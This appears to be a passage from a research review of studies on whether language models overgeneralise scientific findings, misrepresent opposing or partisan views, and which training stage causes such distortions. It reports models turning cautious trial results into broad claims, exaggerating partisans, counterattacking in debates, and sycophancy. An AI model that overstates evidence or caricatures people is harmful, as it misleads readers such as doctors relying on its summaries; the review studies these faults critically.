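On eight of the nine questions, the original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single rating from 0 to 9. The fine-tuned copies spread their probability much more widely, and their explanations sometimes didn't support the ratings they gave. When asked to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy sometimes justified it, but at other times wrote "My response should have been a 9" or "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal copy wrote "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection" to explain a rating for abortion.

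One possible explanation is that the training taught the model to state opinions, which it had previously declined to do. Another is that the model became less coherent. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a copy of the model trained on equally short answers that expressed no preference.

Incoherence of this kind could easily be mistaken for a bad habit of argument. A model that gives reasons against its own conclusion would do badly on almost any test of reasoning, but it can't have learned to argue that way from a list of football teams. Researchers who trained one copy of a model on the original diet posts and another on fair rewrites would therefore also have to check that both copies stayed equally coherent.

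## Do models overgeneralise, and does the habit come from their training text?

Several chatbots released up to early 2025 often stated medical findings more broadly than the abstracts they were summarising. This is closer to a bad habit of argument than skipping steps in an exam is, because it concerns how a model treats evidence when the request is neutral. But no study has tested whether the habit comes from training text, and some of the overgeneralisations counted in the headline figures are harmless changes of tense.

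### From a qualified finding to a general one

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 70B summarised the abstract of a study that tested dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people.

| | Conclusion in the abstract | Llama's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | Not given |
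| Compared with | A placebo | Not given |
| Duration | 26 weeks | Not given |
| Patients | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without two other treatments | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
| Result | It "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar and had no effect on body mass index | It "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar |

The trial supports a claim about two doses over half a year, but Llama's sentence is about the drug in general. A doctor who read only the summary might expect the benefit to last for years.

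Llama turned the finding into a generic, a statement about a whole category that doesn't specify how many members it covers. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" is a generic, but "many statins reduce cardiovascular events" is not. Generics can be true despite exceptions. For instance, *Generics are not quantificational* (2026) points out that "ravens are black" is true even though some ravens are albino.

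People also need little evidence to accept a generic, as Clelland and Haigh (2025) explain in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*. Yet earlier experiments found that students took generics to apply to almost every member of the category. A scientist can therefore write a generic based on a modest trial and defend it by saying that there are exceptions, while readers understand a much wider claim. Readers can't tell from the wording which claim is meant. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo and Allaway (2025) found that about 20% of the everyday generics they analysed expressed only weak generalisations.

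### How the researchers counted broader claims

Peters and Chin-Yee tested four models popular in January 2024 and six popular in March 2025. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals covering many sciences, such as *Nature*.

They classed a text as "generalised" if its account of the results contained at least one of the following, and as "restricted" if it contained none:

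- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, such as "the treatment is effective" where the study found that it was effective
- a recommendation, such as saying that patients should receive a therapy where the study only reported that it helped.

Two researchers classified the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts came from models, classified 100 of them, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

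Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries only with the original texts and didn't assess whether the evidence justified a broader claim. They would therefore have counted a summary that faithfully repeated an overblown abstract as accurate, and an added generalisation as an error even if it was well supported.

### Results for ten models

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries did.

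| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

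Peters and Chin-Yee report that ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The 20 abstracts that were already generalised are subtracted from each model's score but not from the total. The highest figure therefore understates the problem, because Llama 3.3, when told to avoid inaccuracies, broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts that had a restricted conclusion.

The study's other main figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the percentages. After adjusting for the test conditions, the study found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 39 times as high for Llama 3.3's summaries as for the original abstracts. In the raw counts for a plain request, 89 summaries had generalised conclusions, compared with 20 abstracts, or about four and a half times as many.

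Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that six of the ten models overgeneralised significantly and that the Claude models did not, but the boundary between the two groups is less clear than that suggests. ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, produced 41 generalised summaries, only one more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which counts as faithful. ChatGPT-4.5's p-value of 0.047 also misses the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers set because they were running several tests. Claude 2 did stay close to the originals, but Claude 3.7 produced twice as many generalised conclusions as it was given.

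Newer models tended to do worse. With a plain request, the count rose from 51 to 89 between the two Llama models and from 19 to 40 across the three Claude models. OpenAI's models fit the trend less well, because ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also used most of the newer models through their websites, where users can't see or change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Temperature seems to matter a lot, since the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

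The older models overgeneralised almost entirely in medicine. Subtracting the medical counts from the totals for all 200 abstracts shows that 88 of the 100 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and similar journals already contained generalised conclusions. After a plain request, the four older models each wrote generalised conclusions for between 83 and 91 of them. Only 12 of the abstracts could have become broader, so there was little room for an increase. Still, the study mostly shows models failing to keep to the cautious style of medical journals, rather than writing more broadly than scientists do in general.

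### Asking for accuracy made most models worse

Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. DeepSeek's count of generalised conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24. Asking a model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step made no consistent difference.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have something like the trouble people have when told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. Summary length is another possible explanation. They classed a summary as generalised if it made even one general claim anywhere in the results, so if asking for accuracy produced longer summaries, it also created more opportunities for such a claim. Their statistical analysis didn't adjust for length.

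### Comparison with summaries by experts

Human summaries of the same research were much closer to the originals. For 100 medical articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise new studies for doctors. The models had 4.85 times the odds of producing a generalised conclusion. For example, if 40% of the specialists' summaries had contained one, about 76% of the models' would have.

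The combined figure covers models with very different ratios. The ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers ran it outside the ChatGPT website, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison didn't include Claude.

Specialists writing for doctors are unusually careful. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices, which have reasons to hype their universities' research, might overgeneralise more. The headline of Utrecht University's press release about their own study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, is in the present tense and would count as a generalised conclusion under their rules. The release also calls the broader conclusions "inaccurate", which the study didn't establish.

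### Is a broader summary a worse one?

A summary has to leave something out, and readers may want to know what a finding means for people who didn't take part. Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a post on his Substack newsletter, that the study compares summaries with abstracts, the most cautious part of a scientific paper. Scientists routinely generalise well beyond their abstracts in their discussion sections. On his view, the study shows that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but not whether they are exaggerating or drawing reasonable inferences.

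Peters and Chin-Yee answered part of this objection in advance. They accept that generics are often justified and can make science easier to understand. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary wants to know what the original says, and that its authors may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it.

Grawitch's objection is stronger than he claims, judging by the study's own figures. Peters and Chin-Yee published how often each kind of change occurred in the four older models' summaries. For each model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from the past to the present tense. This is because a generic is in the present tense by definition. So in practice, a summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it put a result in the present tense and the abstract didn't.

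Some of these changes are trivial. One abstract concluded that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of early heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. The study counts this change the same way as the one in the dulaglutide summary, although the coffee summary keeps a hedge and would mislead hardly anyone.

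However, tense usually wasn't the only thing that changed. With a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo used generics in 51 of its 200 summaries where the abstract had none, and changed past tense to present in 41. The specialists at *Journal Watch* also had to shorten the articles, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the originals, so a writer can be brief without dropping the limits of a finding. Grawitch is right that the percentages don't measure how often models mislead people, but the dulaglutide summary is still a bad one.

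### Do current models still do this?

Developers have replaced all ten tested models, and no replication on models from 2026 has been found. There is little evidence about later models, and it is mixed.

Grawitch used the study's three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper. The same generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls this result anecdotal, and a single paper about overgeneralisation is an especially easy case.

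In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers found no distortions in the answers of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75 questions about papers on microbes and cancer. They counted an answer as distorted only if it contained something inaccurate. Leaving out a dose or a time limit would count as an omission, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most omissions of the models tested. The models were also extracting facts on request, which is a different task from deciding how broadly to state a paper's conclusion.

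Other researchers have studied AI agents that carry out research tasks, as in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), which cites the 2025 study.

### How models, scientists and the public read generics

Models tend to rate scientific generics as more widely applicable than people do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, and collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. People and models used five-point scales to rate how widely it applied and how credible it was. The table compares the other groups' ratings of the generics with laypeople's.

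| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists who write generics for the public may therefore be understood more broadly than they intend, and models go further than the public.

The high ratings aren't necessarily mistakes. The conclusions came from recent articles in leading journals. One conclusion was that statins reduce the risk of major cardiovascular events, and a reader who knows about many trials of statins has good reason to think the claim applies widely. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus.

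The researchers also asked how best to report a single statistically significant finding of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 26 of 50 responses, and in one it explained that hedging "can dilute the message". Only 19 of the 432 people chose the generic, and most of those who expressed a preference chose "This study suggests that". This is the best sign that later models than those of early 2025 still overgeneralise, though choosing a sentence from a list differs from summarising a paper.

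Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they overrate the credibility of generics. DeepSeek's answers count against this. It rated generics as more widely applicable than any other group did, but chose one in only 2 of 50 responses. A model's interpretation of generics may therefore be a poor guide to when it uses them.

### Why models accept generics

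People don't judge a generic only by how many members of the category it fits. They accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do, because carrying malaria distinguishes mosquitoes from other insects. In 2022, Ryu and colleagues fitted a formula to people's ratings:

acceptance = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

P is people's estimate of how common the property is within the category, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the property points to that category rather than to similar ones, from −3 to 3. Acceptance also runs from −3 to 3. The values of P and C in this table are invented.

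| How common (P) | How distinctive (C) | Predicted acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0 | 1.79 |
| 90 | 2 | 2.31 |

Distinctiveness turns rejection into acceptance when the property is rare, but it makes little difference when nearly every member has the property.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, gave twelve models the same task with 84 generics from the human study and 732 from ordinary text. The models combined the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it judged the generic to be true. Its judgement of whether the generic was too strong a claim was a weaker predictor, and for several models it added nothing once judged truth was accounted for.

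This might help to explain the summaries. If a model treats "dulaglutide is effective" as probably true, it may accept the sentence even though the trial it is summarising supports only a narrower claim. The models can detect overreach, however. In six smaller models, Abassy and colleagues found a direction in the internal state that corresponded to overclaiming, and strengthening it made every model less likely to accept generics.

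Applying this to summaries is speculative, because the study mostly used statements about things like ducks and lions, with no evidence attached. It also didn't examine where the models' judgements came from.

### Did the habit come from training text?

Chin-Yee says in Utrecht University's press release that models "may inherit" the tendency from the texts they train on. Scientists do overgeneralise. Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists automatically, and often unintentionally, extend their findings beyond the people they studied, without first weighing whether the evidence allows it. Surveys of published papers have also found many generics based on small, unrepresentative samples.

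Models that learned to write conclusions from such papers would probably use generics by default. Even in *Nature* and similar journals, where editors select and check the work, 88 out of 100 abstracts generalised. On this account, a model asked to summarise a medical trial writes the way scientists usually do instead of keeping the medical journal's more careful style.

This explanation has two difficulties. First, the careful style is also in the training text, and the abstract in the prompt is an example of it, so a model that was good at using context should have continued in the past tense, as Claude 2 mostly did. Second, if science writing were the whole cause, models trained on much the same published science should overgeneralise about equally, but their counts ranged from 19 to 89. Developers don't publish enough about their training data to rule out that the text differed between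 models.

Popular science writing is another possible source of the habit. News stories and press releases often leave out the dose, the sample and the time limit, and a request for a summary may be closer to the contexts where these texts appear than to a medical journal. If so, models should overgeneralise less when asked to write like a specialist and more when asked to write like a press officer. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend testing such roles but didn't do so.

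Post-training might also reward short, plain answers, especially if raters dislike hedges. ChatGPT-5 often gave the reason that plain statements were easier for non-experts to use when it chose the generic, which fits this explanation. But a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of how training affected it. The increase between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3 doesn't show whether the pretraining text or the post-training was responsible, because Meta changed both.

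None of these studies trained a model, so none tested any of the three explanations. Researchers could test the first by training one copy of a model on medical abstracts and another on the same abstracts with every conclusion rewritten as a generic of similar length. They would then ask both copies for plain summaries of economics papers. If the second copy stated the findings more broadly than the first, it would have learned that from the wording of the medical conclusions.

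## Do models misrepresent opposing views?

We found no study that measures how often language models strawman people by default, or that trained a model on text full of straw men to see what it learned. The nearest evidence is mixed. Six models released by 2024 described American political parties as further apart than their voters are, and models imitating real social media users exaggerated those users' politics. But models answering personal attacks counterattack less often than human politicians do.

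### How could strawmanning be measured?

A test for strawmanning needs a good record of what people think. Suppose a model outputs the claim that critics of the tax study want to tax every shop out of business. Researchers could survey the critics and ask how many want this. If 2 in 100 do, the model has presented a fringe view as typical, even though it could quote a real critic who holds it.

*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes a survey that asked American partisans how willing each party's members were to subvert democracy for their party's benefit. Partisans rated the other party's members as more willing than those members rated their own side. A model that learned from partisans might make the same mistake.

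A model could correctly report that critics oppose a tax cut but invent a foolish reason for their opposition. Surveys might not reveal this error, because they record positions better than reasons. Researchers could instead show critics the model's account of their view and ask whether they recognise it as their own. For comparison, the critics should also rate accounts written by people, because people sometimes reject an accurate description that is unflattering or accept one that improves on their case.

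Several studies address related questions but don't measure whether models misrepresent opposing views. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) checked how much of what a model's summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech, which would expose invented claims. Its partisan finding, however, is about omission: some models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. This is one-sided, but a summary can leave out half a speech without distorting the rest.

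*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes straw men in a checklist for judging political bias in a model's answers. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests whether models can withstand straw men and other fallacies, and *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) uses examples in which a model strawmans an opponent because it was prompted to.

### Straw men in research papers

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. It studies the phrase "rather than" in papers on language processing, where writers use it to reject one alternative in favour of another. The phrase appeared 0.13 times per thousand words in 4,744 papers from 2019, and 0.99 times per thousand in 1,821 papers from 2026.

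The researchers also gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and asked them to write the full papers. GPT-5.6 Sol used the phrase 1.62 times per thousand words and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times, while the original papers used it 0.11 times. The models therefore didn't simply copy how often researchers used the phrase before chatbots existed. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training caused the higher rates.

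Four coders then read 121 sentences from the 2026 papers and judged whether the alternative each sentence rejected was a straw man, which they defined as something no competent researcher in the field would adopt or defend. An annotator had earlier marked 41 of these sentences as annoying and 80 as legitimate. The coders, who couldn't see those labels, found straw men more often in the sentences marked annoying.

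This doesn't show how common straw men are, because the researchers chose the sentences by how annoying they were. Nobody knows how much of each 2026 paper a model wrote. The researchers also acknowledge that their instructions may have drawn attention to straw men, since the example of an annoying sentence rejected an alternative nobody would choose. They also found straw men hard to label.

The pattern the study defines also differs from misrepresenting an opponent. An author who promises "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" makes their own work look better by rejecting something that nobody defends, but doesn't claim that anyone defends it. A model that often writes such sentences might also tend to caricature real critics, but the study didn't test this.

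### Where do models place political parties?

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked whether models exaggerate what American parties believe the way people do. Psychologists attribute this human tendency to the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a group by the traits that set it apart from others. For example, about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population. This difference makes red hair seem typical of them, although about 90% don't have it.

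The same shortcut can turn a political party into a caricature. Suppose supporters of two parties answer a question about health insurance on a scale from 1 (the government should pay) to 7 (people should pay privately). The percentages are invented.

| Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 20% | 2% | 10 |

More Republicans choose 4 than 7, but an answer of 7 distinguishes them from Democrats far better. Anyone who judges Republicans by what is distinctive about them will overestimate how extreme they are.

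The researchers used ten questions of this kind from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey in which people place both themselves and the parties on such scales. They asked six models to place the parties, 20 times for each question, and compared the answers with where the parties' supporters had placed themselves. They measured exaggeration with a number, γ:

predicted position = real position + γ × (real position − other party's real position)

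A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a γ of 1 means it places the party too far from its rival by the full size of the real gap between them. The last column of the next table applies each γ to an invented example in which the true averages are 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats.

| Who placed the parties | γ | Predicted Republican average |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.44 | 4.94 |
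| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.09 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 6.16 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 6.16 |

People exaggerated the difference between the parties, and every model exaggerated it more on average. The reported spread around these averages is wide (2.19 for Llama 3 8B), so ten questions aren't enough to show that this model exaggerates more than people do. The evidence for a gap is stronger for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

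The exaggeration varied by party and by task. In a separate check, GPT-4 placed the Democratic Party about 1.5 points to the left of its supporters' average and the Republican Party about half a point to the right of its own. When the models predicted how each party's supporters would answer a questionnaire about moral values, γ was lower for every model except Qwen2.5, and Llama 3 8B understated the differences between the parties.

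Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate. The models answered a question about where each party stands, but the researchers compared the answers with where the party's voters stand. A party's politicians can be further from the centre than its voters.

Another problem is that the survey data run from 1948 to 2020. One question has answers from 22,629 Democrats, so the averages evidently combine many election years. If the parties moved apart over that time, a model that correctly described them as they are now would seem to exaggerate, and to do so more than the human respondents, many of whom were describing the parties as they were decades ago.

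A clear error on these scales would show that a model rates a party's position as more extreme than it is, as caricatures usually do. But exaggerating a position is only part of making a straw man. The models gave numbers, so the results don't show how they would state the party's reasons or argue against them.

### Did corrective prompts help?

Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts that help people to avoid this mistake. One warned the model about the representativeness heuristic, one asked for reasons, and one showed the model its first answer with the same warning and asked it to revise. They measured the results with a second number, κ:

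κ = representativeness of the party's most distinctive answer, according to the model / share of the party's real supporters who give that answer

Representativeness is the ratio from the example, so a high κ means the model makes an answer highly distinctive of a party when few of its supporters give that answer.

| Source of the answers | No correction | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
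| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Party supporters | 17.8 | – | – | – |

All three prompts lowered κ sharply in the first four models. They made little difference to Qwen2.5, and two of the prompts raised κ in Llama 3 8B. Before prompting, κ in both models was already below the value for real party supporters, so on this measure there was no exaggeration to correct.

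κ also rises when a model repeats the same answer. Suppose a model places Republicans at 5 all 20 times and Democrats at 3 all 20 times. The researchers add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the answer 5 has a count of 21 for Republicans and 1 for Democrats, which gives a ratio of 21. If a quarter of real Republicans choose 5, κ is 21/0.25, or 84. A model that always placed Republicans at 7 and Democrats at 1 would get the same ratio of 21, although its answers would be far more extreme.

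Llama 2 gave the same answer every time to almost every question, and its κ was 83. The prompts may therefore have lowered κ by making the models' answers more varied without making them represent the parties more accurately. Comparing γ with and without the prompts would be a better test.

### Imitating real people

Models can also caricature individuals. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families imitate 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Each model replied to posts that the real person had replied to. It was given only a score for the person's political leaning in one version, and the person's username, profile and 30 of their tweets in the other.

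Most models became more partisan when they saw the tweets. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, about 45% of its replies supported the Republican side if it had only the score, and 95% did if it had their tweets. For people whose overall leaning was neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Some of the partisan replies were in character, though, because people who posted equally often for both sides also counted as neutral. The larger Gemini model came closest to the real users' politics when it had their tweets.

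The researchers used an automatic classifier to detect toxic replies, meaning ones rude enough to drive someone out of a discussion. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. The models produced few toxic replies when given only the political score, but the Google models exceeded the human rate when given the tweets. Nearly all the models also tended to write replies that were more toxic than the typical tweet they were given from the person they were imitating.

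The models also overused emojis and hashtags that show which political side the writer is on. About 13% of the real tweets contained emojis and 4% contained hashtags, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained emojis or hashtags. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. But the models didn't exaggerate every kind of attack on the other side. Some hashtags that attack an opponent, such as #kamalaistheproblem, were slightly rarer in their replies than in real tweets.

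These measurements are fairly strong evidence that models exaggerate when imitating partisans. Nudo and colleagues' explanation has much weaker support. They write that next-token training gives extra weight to slogans and labels because these words help predict the surrounding text, but they didn't train a model or examine any training data.

Next-token training on its own should have the opposite effect. As in the diet forum example, if 4% of tweets contain a hashtag, this training will push a model towards using one in 4% of its tweets.

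Something else probably caused the exaggeration. Post-training could have taught the models to make a role obvious. The prompt's instruction to use the person's profile and tweets to guide tone and priorities may have led them to put a whole personality into one reply. Settings that favour the most probable tokens could also turn a frequent theme into a constant one. Nudo and colleagues say the effects don't come from the design of the prompt, but they tried only two prompts and got very different results.

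The imitation task also differs somewhat from a habit of strawmanning. The model was responding to a prompt to write in someone else's voice, as in the experiments with models matched to partisan communities. A model that exaggerates when imitating a Republican might still describe Republican views fairly in answer to a neutral question.

### Answering a personal attack

If models argue like the politicians in their training text, they should answer insults with insults. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character. Five models replied to the same attacks, first as an unnamed debater and then as the candidate under attack.

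The researchers sorted the replies into three types. For example, when Donald Trump said Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina to be president, she could reply that she had travelled to dozens of countries a year (a rebuttal), that stamina isn't what makes a good president (an undercutter), or that Trump was a corrupt liar (a counterattack).

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
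| Real candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as an unnamed debater | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models as the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The models counterattacked about half as often as the candidates did, even when playing those candidates. This is evidence against the simplest version of the inheritance theory, in which a model copies what people usually do in the same situation. Gajewska and colleagues regard the lower rate as a weakness, because character is a legitimate issue in an election, but it is reassuring for anyone worried about models learning bad habits from political argument.

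Individual models varied widely around these averages, though. GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked in only 2% or 3% of its replies, while Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1 did so in 23% to 26%. The candidates' rate was 32%, but with 97 exchanges, chance could explain much of the gap between them and those two models.

The labels are also not fully independent, because GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, two of the five models tested, classified the replies alongside one human expert. Each model agreed reasonably well with the expert (Cohen's kappa of 0.62 and 0.63).

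Gajewska and colleagues attribute the models' restraint to safety training, which rewards harmless answers. This is plausible, but they didn't compare any model with a version that lacked such training. Another possible reason is that televised debates reward candidates for damaging an opponent, an incentive that doesn't apply to models.

When the models did counterattack, they were often harsher than the situation called for. Grok, playing Trump, replied "I embarrass losers who try to smear me" when accused of embarrassing women. This resembles the overacting that Nudo and colleagues found.

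A rebuttal that avoids personal attacks can still be unfair if it misstates what the opponent said. The researchers would have counted such a rebuttal as a logical defence, so a model could have scored well here while misrepresenting its opponent every time.

### Fallacies on request

The wording of a request strongly affects whether a model will argue badly. In DeflectBench, the test of whether models would dodge a claim on request, Kanke gave each model the same 80 claims with the request worded in several ways. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused most requests that mentioned a political campaign, but almost none from a user who wanted examples for debate students. The topic of the claim made little difference.

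Kanke asked for a deflection in even the vaguest prompt, so these results show that models can deflect, not that they tend to without being asked. The benchmark also left out straw men.

### Do models answer the argument in front of them?

Writing a counterargument is a more natural test, because a model has to understand a view to answer it. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) had four models reply to 50 opinions from Change My View as part of *ArgBench*, a collection of 46 tasks involving arguments. They trained one copy of each model on writing counterarguments and another on the collection's other tasks. Three people rated the replies from 1 to 5 for how well they argued, how well they opposed the original post and how relevant they were.

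| Model | Training | Argument | Opposition | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 22B | This task | 3.49 | 3.49 | 2.67 |
| | Other tasks | 2.68 | 2.81 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | This task | 3.23 | 3.19 | 2.65 |
| | Other tasks | 2.51 | 2.74 | 2.09 |
| Mistral 7B | This task | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.53 |
| | Other tasks | 2.46 | 2.75 | 2.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | This task | 2.25 | 2.47 | 1.98 |
| | Other tasks | 2.13 | 2.43 | 2.03 |

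Every copy scored lowest on relevance. We would expect this if the models were answering claims that the posters hadn't made. But a reply could also score low because it wandered off the subject or made poor use of the background information supplied with each post, and the ratings don't separate these faults.

Training on counterarguments to forum posts raised the relevance of replies from three of the four models and hardly changed it for Phi-3.5-MoE. So training on this kind of debate didn't generally make the models miss the point more often. But the comparison copies had trained on quite different tasks, such as labelling the parts of an argument, so practice at writing replies may explain the improvement. The models are also fairly small, and stronger ones may do better.

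*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024), an older study of the same forum, collected ratings of the content, grammar, logic, relevance and overall effectiveness of replies by GPT-3.5 and other early models. It also found that one model, PaLM 2, argued for the original opinion instead of against it about 10% of the time. But neither study asked raters, or the people who had posted the opinions, whether the replies stated the original view fairly.

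## Which stage of training produces the distortions, and does later training remove them?

Nobody has traced overgeneralisation or strawmanning to a particular stage of training. Researchers have traced cognitive biases, political stance, sycophancy and hedging to particular stages, which differ by trait. Pretraining seems to create lasting tendencies, but some only appear after instruction tuning, and preference training is the most likely reason that models drop their hedges. Later training can weaken a tendency without removing it.

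### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

An early study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), attributed the distortions to instruction tuning. It compared base models with their tuned versions on cognitive biases, which are regular departures from rational judgement that psychologists have found in people.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, is the closest of these to distorted argument. One example is the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. The researchers also tested the certainty effect, a preference for a sure reward over a risky one that is worth more on average, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000.

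They scored each bias by comparing two sets of questions:

bias score = share of target answers on questions that invite the bias − share on neutral questions

For belief bias, the target was the correct answer. The neutral questions used made-up words such as "zint" and "thade", which a model can have no beliefs about. If a model judged 90% of arguments correctly when common sense pointed to the right answer, and 70% when the words were made up, it would score 0.20.

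| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, instruction tuning | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, instruction and preference training | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction tuning | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction tuning | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

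Every tuned model was more biased than its base model on these measures. The results for a third bias were less consistent.

A score near zero doesn't prove that a base model is unbiased, though, because a model that can't judge validity at all will guess, and its guesses will be equally accurate for diamonds and zints. The researchers also measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but for the base models they compared the probabilities of a few prewritten answers. Instruction tuning may therefore have made the models good enough at the task to reveal a bias they already had.

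### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested that possibility in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which produced 12 tuned models, and measured 32 biases in each.

If instruction data caused the biases, models tuned on the same data should have resembled each other. If the biases came from pretraining, models with the same base should have. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups, using the silhouette score:

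silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

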